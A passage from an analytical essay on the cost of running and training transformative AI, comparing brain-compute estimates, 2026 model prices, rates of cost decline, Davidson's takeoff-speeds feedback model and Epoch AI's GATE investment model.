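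They argued in their defence that each probability already assumes success in the earlier steps, and that multiplying such probabilities is correct even when the steps depend on one another. They said they had raised their estimate for chip production for this reason, and lowered those for regulation and war because governments would feel threatened by AI this capable.

This answers the mathematical objection, but the estimates are very hard to make. Nobody has much intuition about how fast factories would be built in a world where AI could already do most work for $25 an hour, and small errors compound. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had overestimated every step's chance of failure by a factor of two, the correct total would be 12%, within the range of the contest's judges. The chain is useful for showing how many things have to go right, but it can't support a figure as precise as 0.4%.

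### Why another estimate was $10

In the same year, Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* put the cost of running a human brain's worth of computation at about $10 an hour. Davidson concluded that once AI could do a task, it would probably cost less than a person, so he left running costs out of his measure of AI ability.

| | Davidson | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, FLOP per second | 10^15 | 10^20 to 10^21 |
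| Chip, FLOP per second | 10^14 (Nvidia A100) | 10^15 (Nvidia H100) |
| Rent per chip-hour | $1 | $2.50 |
| Chips needed | 10 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Cost per hour | $10 | $250,000 to $2.5 million |
| Work covered | Cognitive tasks | Nearly all tasks, including physical ones |

The disagreement is entirely about how much computation a brain performs. Carlsmith's research, which both sides used, is consistent with anything from about 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP per second. Hardware prices don't explain the difference, since Davidson's chips were four times more expensive for the same computation. On the H100, the computation he assumed for a brain would have cost only $2.50 an hour.

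The correction for complicated neurons is the weaker of the two that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made. It is based on the computation needed to imitate a neuron in detail, which can be far more than the computation needed to do the neuron's useful work. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, for example, takes vastly more computation than doing the same sums directly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that an AI might need much less computation than a brain, since an AI in a call centre doesn't need a sense of smell or athletic reflexes. They thought it might equally need more, because early designs tend to be inefficient.

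Davidson's figure also has weaknesses. He noted that strong demand for AI could push chip prices back up, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run.

### What AI work costs in 2026

Companies now sell AI models that do paid work, so we can look at prices directly. Anthropic charges $50 for a million tokens of output from Claude Fable and $5 for the same amount from Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. A model that writes 50 tokens a second continuously produces 180,000 tokens an hour, which would cost $9 from Fable and $0.90 from Haiku. Customers also pay for the text a model reads, so the total cost is higher.

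This price also limits how much computation Fable can be using. At the H800 rental price calculated earlier, $9 buys about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or 10^15 FLOP per second for an hour. Unless Anthropic sells far below cost, Fable can't be using much more than that. Davidson's figure for the brain is also 10^15 FLOP per second, which is 100,000 times less than the lower figure of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

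But an hour of Fable's output isn't necessarily worth an hour of a person's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

When a model is unreliable, the employer also pays for failed attempts and for someone to check the results:

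cost per accepted task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose a task takes a person an hour and costs $50 in wages. A model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and the same person needs fifteen minutes to check each result. Each accepted result then costs $29. If the model were free, this would fall only to $25, because checking accounts for most of the cost. If the model still cost $2 per attempt but succeeded only a quarter of the time, each accepted result would cost $58, more than paying the person to do the task.

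For work done on a computer, 2026 prices support Davidson's view. Running a model is cheap enough, and the remaining question is whether it does the job well. So 16% now looks much too low for this kind of work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could still be right about the economy as a whole, because their criterion also includes physical jobs, and token prices don't measure the cost of robots.

Both estimates measured hardware in FLOP per second. This is only a rough guide to running costs because memory and the connections between chips also matter, as they do for brain simulations. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

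### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price at which AI could reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. On average the price fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

One of Roodman and Bye's examples is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. Reaching that score cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025, and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna just under eighteen months later. The price fell roughly 80-fold a year, much faster than the average, because prices drop fastest when an ability is new. They fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of ability can briefly charge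 extra, until competitors catch up.

How fast the cost falls also depends on the test. Epoch AI's earlier estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites research that found the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another.

Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. One reader replied that they had left out the cost of retries and human checking, which probably falls much more slowly. Another pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the decline in cost may come from a subsidy that will end.

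*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline, based on about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,000 models. Adjusted for quality, the price per token fell by roughly 40 to 50% a year, depending on the version of the paper. The price per completed task showed no clear fall, because newer models use many more tokens to reason before they answer, which offset the lower price per token.

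The two results are compatible if they describe different buyers. Roodman and Bye follow a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Zhu's rate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data changes the yearly price movement by a factor of 1.6, though it hardly changes the ranking of the models.

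The table applies these rates to an AI that can do a person's job but costs $10,000 an hour when it first appears. The last column applies them to the gap of five orders of magnitude that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described. The 49% comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and is the yearly increase in chip performance per dollar since 2023.

| What improves | Yearly rate | Years from $10,000 to $25 | Years to close five orders of magnitude |
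|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extrapolated | 27% more per dollar | 25 | 48 |
| Chips since 2023 | 49% more per dollar | 15 | 29 |
| Price per token, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 40 to 50% cheaper | 8 to 12 | 16 to 23 |
| Price of a benchmark score, two years on (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7-fold cheaper | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| Price of a benchmark score, average (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold cheaper | 2.3 | 4.5 |

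Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed twenty years, from 2023 to 2043. The price would have to fall 1.8-fold a year to close their gap in that time. Better chips alone would not achieve this, since even their faster recent rate is 1.5-fold a year. More efficient models would have to supply the remaining 1.2-fold, far less than the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that Epoch AI has measured. Training efficiency isn't the same as efficiency in use, but only a very pessimistic estimate would put yearly gains in the latter below 1.2-fold.

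### The first buyer pays the most

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling, while the price of the best available ability is rising. Ben Cottier explains the connection in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Reasoning models give better answers the longer they run, so buyers can spend more to get the best result. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest top models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. Buyers who can wait pay far less. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier.

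Whether AI is affordable therefore depends on who needs it and how soon. An accounting firm can wait until an AI accountant costs less than a human one. A government racing a rival, or an AI company that wants to automate its own research, might pay $10,000 an hour because it needs far fewer hours. A million hours at that price would cost $10 billion, a little more than OpenAI was on course to spend on research computing in 2025. An AI that expensive could still pass Karnofsky's test about science if a million hours were enough to develop a technology that transformed the world.

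### A billion workers

Replacing a large part of the workforce takes many more hours. A billion people who each work 2,000 hours a year supply two trillion hours. The table compares the cost of that many hours of AI work with world output of $115 trillion.

| Cost per hour | Cost per year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $50 trillion | 43% |
| $10 | $20 trillion | 17% |
| $1 | $2 trillion | 1.7% |
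| $0.10 | $200 billion | 0.17% |

At $250,000 an hour, running enough AI to do the work of a billion people would cost more than 4,000 times world output. At $10 an hour it would cost about a sixth of world output, which the world could pay if the AI replaced work that people now do for wages. But in most cases employers would have no reason to pay $10 an hour, because a billion workers is more than a quarter of the world's workforce and many of them earn less than that. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an AI would have to cost about $10 an hour to undercut knowledge workers in rich countries and about $1 to undercut the world's median worker.

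At $1 an hour, AI would compete with most workers on price, and at $0.10 the total would be comparable to what AI companies already spend on chips and data centres each year. Training would add little to the hourly cost. Even a $700 billion training run, the most expensive that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought compatible with their bar, adds only 35 cents an hour when spread over two trillion hours.

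Economic growth would reduce the burden much more slowly than falling prices would. Cutting it from 17% of world output to 1.7% would take 78 years of 3% growth, but three to five years if prices fell at Zhu's per-token rate and eleven months at Roodman and Bye's average rate.

The hardware for this many hours may exist fairly soon. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected memory chip shipments to estimate how many AI agents could run on the computing hardware produced over the next two years. They estimate tens to hundreds of millions with today's most capable models, or billions with cheaper ones, although Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the upper limit as nearly two billion. An agent that runs all year works 8,760 hours, so about 230 million agents could supply a billion workers' hours. Li and Bye warn that slow data centre construction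 could delay full use of this hardware.

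## Davidson's model: AI that enlarges the economy that pays for it

An AI that could do a fifth of people's work would enlarge the economy, attract investment, and help with the research that makes AI cheaper. The estimates so far leave out these effects, but Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* models them. The four growth rates that were constant in the earlier formula for closing the gap between cost and budget can all rise in this model as the gap closes, so advances in AI help fund further advances.

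Davidson started from Cotra's model but chose a more demanding target, an AI that can do every cognitive task. That includes the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber working out what to fix. He thinks this would take about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times Cotra's median.

### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson measures progress by the share of cognitive tasks AI can do, weighting each task by the wages people earned from it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task if companies could profitably use it for that task within a year. The main quantity in the model is the gap in effective training compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. In the central case, the gap is a factor of 10,000, from 10^32 to 10^36 FLOP.

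There is little evidence for this figure. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If that difference alone explains why humans can do all human work and chimpanzees less than a fifth of it, a tenfold increase in training computation might be enough. But AI is far better at some tasks than others, which could make the gap larger. Extrapolations from early GPT models suggested that the hardest language benchmarks would take 10,000 to 100,000 times as much training computation as the easiest, and jobs vary more than benchmarks do. Davidson wouldn't be surprised if the gap were a factor of 10 or of 100 million.

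A narrower gap shortens the time between AI doing 20% of tasks and full automation, but if full automation still requires 10^36 FLOP, it also delays full automation. With a gap of only a factor of ten, AI can't do 20% of tasks until 10^35 FLOP, so it gives the economy and the researchers little help before then.

### How the loop works

1. **Effective compute.** The effective compute of the largest training run is the money spent on it, times FLOP per dollar, times the gain from better algorithms.
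2. **Tasks.** More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which Davidson calls f. The world also needs enough chips to run the AI in place of the people who do those tasks now. This second condition seldom causes a delay, because a world that can afford such a large training run already has a lot of chips.
3. **Output.** AI labour adds to human labour, and the economy produces more.
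4. **Research.** AI also does a share of the research on chips and algorithms, so both improve faster.
5. **Spending.** A larger economy, spending a larger share of its output on chips, pays for a bigger training run, and the loop starts again.

For the third step, the simple version of the model uses a standard formula from growth economics:

output = K^0.5 × L^(0.5 × (1 − f)) × C^(0.5 × f)

K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, L is the number of human workers, and C is the effective compute available for running AI. As f, the share of tasks AI does, rises from zero to one, an ordinary economy of people and machines becomes one in which AI has replaced the people. AI's contribution to growth is roughly f times half the growth rate of C. If C grows 2.7-fold a year, AI that does 20% of tasks adds about 10% a year to output, and AI that does 60% adds about 35%.

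Research works in a similar way, except that machines and laboratories make up 30% of the input to chip research and none of the input to software research. From data on graphics chips since 2006, Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative chip research has doubled FLOP per dollar about 5.2 times. For algorithms he uses 1.25 doublings, half of what the AlexNet measurements imply, for the same reasons that Cotra assumed slower progress in her own estimate.

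Because these returns depend on the total of past research, higher spending alone takes a long time to speed up progress in chips. If annual spending on chip research suddenly started growing by 19% a year, the total would take more than ten years to grow that fast. AI can add research labour much faster than companies can train people. In the simple version, AI contributes more to growth in research than additional human effort does once it performs about 25% of the tasks. For growth in the number of chips produced, the threshold is about 45%.

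### When investors wake up

Davidson assumes that investment rises slowly until governments and large companies "wake up" to what AI could be worth. In the model, this happens when AI can do about 6% of the economy's tasks, which would be worth roughly $3 trillion a year. They then expand AI as fast as they can. The table shows Davidson's growth rates as yearly figures and uses his value of $85 trillion for world output.

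| Investment | Starting level | Recent yearly growth | Yearly growth after wake-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips of all kinds | $550 billion, 0.6% of world output | 6 to 20% | 25% |
| Largest training run's share of the world's computing | 0.01% | 4.5-fold (2012 to 2018) | 2.1-fold |
| Chip research | $70 billion, 0.08% of world output | 4 to 5% | 19% |
| AI software research | $20 billion, 0.02% of world output | 22% | 28% |

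The 25% for chips is Davidson's guess at how quickly factories could expand, since he expects supply to limit growth more than willingness to pay. He looked at the growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory, and munitions production in the Second World War, which mostly grew by 22 to 57% a year. He calls the numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

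The second row allows the fastest jump. One company could buy most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and make the largest training run a hundred times bigger without anyone building a new factory. But this can happen only once, and the more developers scale up before AI becomes very capable, the less they can scale up this way afterwards.

Davidson's model caps spending on chips at 10% of world output, spending on chip research at 3%, and the largest training run at 10% of the world's computing. Davidson based the first cap on wages, which take about 60% of output. If AI did the work of human brains, people might pay a comparable share to rent the chips, and he reduced this to 10% to allow for other costs. The caps on chips and training runs together allow spending of about 1% of world output on a single run, four times Cotra's limit of 1% of American GDP. The cap on chip spending rarely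 matters, because AI can usually do every task before spending gets that high.

### One run, year by year

A simplified version of the model, built from the formulas above, shows how the loop speeds up. The model starts when AI can do 20% of tasks, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds another 20 percentage points. The largest run already uses its maximum share of the world's computing. Spending on chips as a share of output grows by 21% a year, and human research grows at the rates in the table. Output and research respond to the previous year's growth in computing.

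| Year | Tasks AI can do at the start | Growth of output | Growth of chip spending | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Gain from algorithms | Growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 2 | 28% | 17% | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 3 | 37% | 26% | 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 4 | 49% | 43% | 1.7-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.8-fold | 6.2-fold |
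| 5 | 65% | 87% | 2.3-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 20-fold |

By the end of the fifth year, AI can do 91% of tasks, and automating the rest takes less than two more months. The total is 5.1 years, close to the 5.0 years in Davidson's medium case. His own estimate is a little shorter. In Open Philanthropy's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gives a 50% chance that this step takes less than three years and an 80% chance that it takes less than ten, provided full automation comes this century.

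Switching off parts of the simplified model separates their effects. "Higher output" means the growth that AI causes beyond an ordinary 3% a year.

| Effects included | Years from 20% of tasks to all |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4 |
| Higher spending share | 9.6 |
| Higher output | 9.1 |
| AI doing research | 7.1 |
| Higher spending share and higher output | 7.5 |
| Higher output and AI doing research | 6.1 |
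| Higher spending share and AI doing research | 6.0 |
| All three | 5.1 |

The three effects together save 6.3 years. The saving from each depends on which others are already included, but averaged over every order of adding them, AI research saves 3.3 years, higher output 1.6 and the higher spending share 1.4. So a little over half of the speed-up comes from cheaper computation and better algorithms, and the rest from a bigger budget.

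Growth that AI causes therefore matters much more than ordinary growth, which saves only about four months over the same period. But most AI-driven growth comes late, with output growing by less than 20% in each of the first two years and by 87% in the fifth, when AI can already do most tasks. The boom is therefore little help in forecasting when someone can afford the first very capable systems, because those systems must exist before they can cause it.

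These figures probably understate the loop's effect. When Davidson removed the effects of automation from the full model, the medium case took 14.0 years, while the comparable row here, with only the higher spending share, gives 9.6. One likely reason is that his model makes research less productive as chips and algorithms approach their physical limits, whereas the simplified version keeps research productivity constant. Across his scenarios, automation usually made the step about two and a half times faster.

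### The 2025 update

In the original model, full automation arrives in about 2040. A 2025 update kept the structure and changed two inputs, which moved the date to about 2030.

The first change was to use Epoch AI's measurements of training compute and algorithmic progress, which imply that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold under Davidson's inputs. This change alone brings the model's date for full automation forward to late 2034.

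The second change was to the amount of computation required. The update assumes that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's curve has six orders of magnitude between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do them all. Placing the 2024 systems at 2.5% on that curve lowers the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000. This change alone gives a date of 2032, and both changes together give late 2028.

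The 2.5% figure is a judgement based on interviews with researchers and on tests in which AI systems did a few hours' worth of research engineering. The date isn't very sensitive to it. If the 2024 systems could do only 1% of tasks, the requirement would be five times higher, adding about eight months if progress continued at 12-fold a year. Widening the gap from six orders of magnitude to eight has a larger effect, adding almost two years at the same pace and longer if progress slows.

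The update also accounts for limits on funding. Training computation could keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030. After that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train its next models and about as much again to serve customers, nearly $1 trillion in total. Few companies would do that unless full automation looked very close. The central scenario therefore assumes that growth in training computation slows from fourfold a year to threefold in 2027 and 2.5-fold by 2030, and that algorithmic progress slows less.

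Even so, AI in this scenario can do 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them during 2028. The aggressive scenario reaches full automation in 2026 and the conservative one in about 2035. The average is 2030.

The loop has a much smaller effect in the update than in Davidson's original. People still do most of the research until 2028, and AI's help brings full automation forward by only one or two years. At 12-fold a year, effective compute grows 10,000-fold in 3.7 years without any help from AI, which is faster than in the simplified model with all three effects.

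The update probably understates the path's cost. In the central scenario, developers train their 2027 models in data centres that cost about $10 billion to build, but this figure leaves out the rest of a developer's computing. GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, by Epoch AI's estimate, whereas OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024.

### Objections and replies

In Davidson's model, spending accelerates when AI reaches 6% of tasks and then grows at fixed rates, whatever the expected profit. If early systems earned less than investors had hoped, real companies would cut back, but spending in the model would keep growing.

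Davidson replies that willingness to pay won't be the main limit after wake-up. AI that could do 20% of tasks might add $10 trillion a year to world output, compared with perhaps $100 billion a year spent on chip research. In 2022, nobody could have bought $100 billion worth of AI chips, because Nvidia's data-centre business sold only about $10 billion a year. The exact rule also makes little difference. In the updated model, raising the growth of the chip-spending share from 19% to 40% a year brings the date forward by only about four months. I find this convincing for the years after wake-up, but it doesn't show that investors will wake up at 6% rather than at 2% or 15%, or that they won't pull back earlier.

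Another objection is that output depends on more than cognitive labour. A house still takes bricks and a building site, however many AI workers there are. The full model includes such a limit, but the simple formula above does not. With machines, buildings and technology held fixed, unlimited cognitive labour can raise output only about fourfold. Output in the simplified run grows 4.4-fold in five years, so its later years are too optimistic unless people also build a great deal of new capital.

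Davidson thinks the full model errs in the other direction. In it, general technology improves at a fixed rate, so physical capital takes decades to start doubling every year. He expects billions of AI workers to design factories that could reach that rate much sooner. He also doesn't model physical labour separately, so the model gives no estimate of how long it would take to build enough robots.

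Workers also need time to change jobs. If AI takes over 20% of tasks, output rises by about 25% only once the people who did them have moved to the other 80%. That move requires retraining and new ways of organising work, and will probably meet some resistance from the people being replaced. In his post for Open Philanthropy, Davidson accepts that the use of AI will lag behind its abilities. He expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all tasks in about three years, but he expects the economy to take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%.

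Both limits on output add little time. If AI added nothing to output until it could do everything, the simplified run would take 6.0 years instead of 5.1. Davidson expects much shorter delays in AI research, where the companies that build the AI are also its first users and regulation is lighter. Research is also the stronger part of the loop.

Davidson argues that automation's effect on growth depends on how fast it happens. Automating 90% of tasks lets everyone concentrate on the remaining 10%, which can raise output about tenfold. That is growth of 26% a year if it takes ten years, but only 0.8% a year if it takes 300. This is Davidson's explanation for why growth never exploded as people automated most of the work of 1700, when the majority farmed.

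Given where the saved time comes from, the most serious doubt is whether AI can speed up research as much as the model assumes. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that test new algorithms. All the data behind Davidson's estimates come from decades when the computation available for experiments grew exponentially. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend much of their time waiting for results.

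Davidson examined the extreme case, in which AI does all the software research and the number of chips stays the same. Progress then speeds up by itself only if each doubling of past research more than doubles the efficiency of the algorithms. His figure, 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research, is just above that threshold. He put the chance of such a self-sustaining acceleration at about 85% before considering limits on computation and 65% after. He expected it to multiply software efficiency by 100 to 1,000 before slowing down. Even below the threshold, a sudden abundance of AI researchers could produce several quick doublings.

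## The GATE model: how much it would pay to invest

Davidson chose when spending on AI speeds up and how fast it then grows. *GATE* (2025) describes a model, released by Epoch AI in March 2025, that instead calculates how much spending would make people best off in the long run. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, and an endogenous quantity is one that a model calculates rather than takes as an input.

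The model has one imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner. Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and AI. Money for AI buys chips or pays for research that improves chips and algorithms. The planner uses the chips either to train better AI, which increases the share of tasks AI can do, or to run AI workers on tasks it can already do. As in Davidson's model, more AI labour raises output, which leaves more to divide the next year. The planner knows in advance how each plan would turn out and picks the one that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

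### The three parts

The first part turns money into effective compute. Let Q be the number of FLOP that the world's AI chips can perform in a year, H the yearly FLOP that a dollar's worth of new chips provides, and S the gain from better algorithms since 2025:

effective compute = Q × S

yearly change in Q = H × new chips at list price − 0.3 × Q

The last term means that 30% of chips wear out each year. Better algorithms get more out of every chip already in use, while better chip designs only benefit new chips. Research has steeply diminishing returns. The rate of progress is proportional to research spending to the power 0.14, so ten times as much money speeds it up by only 38%. Algorithms can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025 and chips 100,000 times, and progress slows as they approach those limits.

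The second part turns training into automation. Epoch AI took its central estimate of the computation needed to automate every task, 10^36.5 FLOP, from Cotra's report. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and that share begins to rise at about 10^30.6 FLOP:

share of tasks = 10% + 90% × (log10 of effective training compute − 30.6) ÷ 5.9

Each tenfold increase therefore adds about 15 percentage points. Letting a model run for longer can substitute for some training. In the default version, using 100,000 times as much computation per task has about the same effect as 300 times as much training. A training run of 10^34 FLOP is therefore enough for AI to do every task, including physical work, although the hardest tasks would then be extremely expensive. GATE does not include a separate cost for robots.

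The third part is the economy:

output = A × K^0.35 × N^0.65

N = (average of n^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

K is ordinary capital, n is the amount of human and AI labour on one task, and N is the labour of the whole economy. A is all other technology, which stays fixed. The parameter ρ, −0.65 by default, sets how strongly tasks complement each other. Because the economy needs some of every kind of work, the tasks AI can't yet do hold back output.

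To compare plans, the planner adds up the value of consumption per person, c, over all future years t:

value in year t = e^(−0.0475 × t) × (c^(−0.45) − 1) ÷ (−0.45)

The first factor combines a 5% annual discount rate, which makes later consumption count for less, with 0.25% population growth. The second factor makes an extra dollar worth less to people who are already rich.

### A quarter of world output

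*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default inputs, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI's earlier announcement of *GATE* gave a figure of 20%, or nearly $20 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that the world saves about 27% of its output for all purposes, so the planner would put most of the world's savings into AI. Actual spending on AI computing in 2024 was about $200 billion, or 0.2% of output. The planner gets from there to $25 trillion at once by raising the share of output spent on AI, while a budget growing at an ordinary 3% a year would take more than 160 years.

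In GATE, world growth reaches 23% a year in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider "far too aggressive to be plausible". Growth can exceed 20% when AI does only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI does between 50% and 70% of them. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tested the online version for their podcast, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), and read its default date for full automation as 2035 or 2040. Both before and after studying the model, they put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. The forecast also depends on the planner investing $25 trillion in 2025, and actual investment did not reach that amount.

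Much of the early growth comes from pooling the world's chips. At the start of 2025, the largest training run had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. With the longest running times, the share of tasks automated would start to rise after a run about 230 times larger. Epoch AI's default figure for all the computation available to AI in a year is 10^28 FLOP, 200 times that run, so the planner could come close to the threshold within a year by using every chip for one training run. No company can do that, because its rivals own or rent most of the chips.

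### How much the inputs matter

Epoch AI's documentation lists the computation needed for full automation among the most important inputs. The table applies the formula above to the lowest, default and highest values users can choose for this input, again with the longest running times.

| FLOP needed for full automation | Increase in the largest run before automation rises | Increase before AI can do everything | Tasks added by each tenfold increase |
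|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 6-fold | 63,000-fold | 22 points |
| 10^36.5 | 230-fold | 200 million-fold | 15 points |
| 10^41 | 24,000-fold | 6 trillion-fold | 11 points |

Raising the requirement for full automation from the default to the maximum increases it 30,000-fold, but increases the requirement for automation to start only about 100-fold. Users set the gap between the start of automation and full automation as a fraction of the total distance, so a higher requirement also widens the gap. Benzell found that world growth still reached 10% a year within a decade at the highest requirement. He objected that a useful model should be able to represent a future in which AI doesn't transform the economy soon. When Fradkin narrowed the gap from 55% to 40% of the distance, the boom started in 2028 instead of 2027.

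Stronger complementarity reduces the return on partial automation, and so the amount worth spending on it. The next table shows how much unlimited AI labour could raise output above that of an economy without AI if ordinary capital stayed fixed.

| Complementarity | AI does 30% of tasks | AI does 50% | AI does 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (ρ = −0.2) | 4.0-fold | 15-fold | 7,900-fold |
| Default (ρ = −0.65) | 1.8-fold | 3.1-fold | 45-fold |
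| Default, workers can't change tasks | 1.4-fold | 2.0-fold | 10-fold |
| Strong (ρ = −5) | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 6.0-fold |

Growth can be rapid even with strong complementarity. If AI went from doing nothing to doing half of all tasks in five years, a 1.7-fold rise in output would still mean growth of 11% a year. Potlogea and Ho likewise found that growth usually still accelerated sharply within the first five years under much stricter bottlenecks. Once AI can do everything, no human bottleneck remains, so complementarity hardly reduces the value of full automation itself. It mainly affects how much the planner earns before then.

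The model's weak point is that it uses one number for how easily any task can substitute for any other. Benzell points out that nobody knows how to estimate whether trimming hedges can substitute for driving a bus. He recommends the stricter settings, because a few indispensable tasks can hold back the economy even if most tasks are easy to replace. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, adds that complementarity will change as AI improves. An AI that now makes an experienced worker more productive might later replace or supervise that worker.

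Adjustment costs are the extra costs of expanding quickly. Chip factories are slow to build, so a buyer who wants many more chips at once has to pay far more for each. If x is the number of new chips bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the model's default is:

price paid ÷ list price = ((2x + 1)^4 − 1) ÷ (8x)

Replacing the 30% of chips that wear out costs 2.3 times the list price. Doubling the stock of chips in a year costs 16 times the list price, and tripling it costs 53 times. Epoch AI wrote in the announcement that investment in computing hardware might rise about fifty-fold, to over 10% of world output. With the default starting values, fifty times as much money buys only 3.3 times as many chips in the first year.

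Nobody has measured the exponent, so 4 is a judgement. Epoch AI uses 2 for ordinary capital and assumes that chip production is considerably harder to expand. The planner keeps buying chips until the next dollar's worth, measured at list price, would cost more than it is worth. Suppose that with an exponent of 4 the planner stops after spending $10 trillion. If every additional chip were equally valuable, an exponent of 3 would raise the best budget to about $41 trillion and an exponent of 5 would lower it to about $4.6 trillion. The real difference would be smaller, because each additional chip is worth less when there are more of them, but plausible exponents would still change the budget by trillions of dollars.

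A higher discount rate also lowers the best budget, because the costs come before the benefits. At 5% a year, consumption ten years from now counts for 61% as much as consumption today, compared with 74% at 3% and 50% at 7%, the two ends of Epoch AI's range. The boom itself can matter more than the discount rate. If people become ten times richer, an extra dollar is worth 1/28 as much to them, which gives the planner a strong reason to let people consume more now. Benzell thinks real households might cut their saving even more than the model allows, and would rather let users set the saving rate directly.

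### Why nobody spends that much

Potlogea and Ho explain the $25 trillion by pointing to the roughly $50 trillion that workers earn each year, much of which would go to AI after full automation. A private investor would have good reason to spend heavily, since whoever owns the AI could collect that money. The reason is weaker for a planner who cares about everyone, because the world as a whole gains from the additional output, not from income moving from workers to the owners of AI.

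By assumption, the planner also knows that enough computation will eventually automate every task, and how much each task needs. It can therefore spend trillions of dollars for years before AI earns much. A real investor has to consider that progress might stop at 30% of tasks, leaving too little valuable work for a huge number of chips.

Epoch AI built an optional version of the model with a less confident planner. Potlogea and Ho had this planner assume a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks. They also had it underestimate the effectiveness of research by a factor of ten, to represent companies that can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Together these changes reduced AI investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still more than $16 trillion. The change to research made almost no difference by itself. When they also assumed that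 workers could never change tasks, growth was still 12% a year once AI did 40% of tasks.

I don't think this settles whether the difference arises because gains are hard to capture. The adjustment applies only to research, so the planner still receives the full benefit of every chip and every trained model. A real developer usually keeps much less, because competition soon passes most of the benefit to customers. Competing developers also duplicate each other's work. Benzell would divide the computation available for training by five to account for the leading companies, though he thought this might delay progress by only a year.

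Competition could also push spending above the planner's level. Golub notes that if the winner can expect to dominate a market, companies may spend more to get ahead than the technology is worth to society. He adds that AI research carries risks that fall on people other than its developers, such as the loss of control over weapons. The model leaves out these risks, so its optimal budget could be too high even for a planner who knew that scaling would work.

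The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also reviewed the model and thought it far too cautious. He objected that it effectively ignores AI researchers that are faster and better than people, and found that its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his own median forecast. Potlogea and Ho take the criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence. They say they can't identify the main reason actual investment is so much lower, but still think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little. That conclusion depends on whether the gap comes from investors' mistakes or from things that investors know and the model leaves out.

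### Scaling in steps

In a later article, Epoch AI called the $25 trillion result dubious and said that uncertain investors would probably increase computing about tenfold, sell the resulting AI and see what it earned before deciding whether to continue, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They would then lose far less if AI turned out to be less profitable than they had hoped. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

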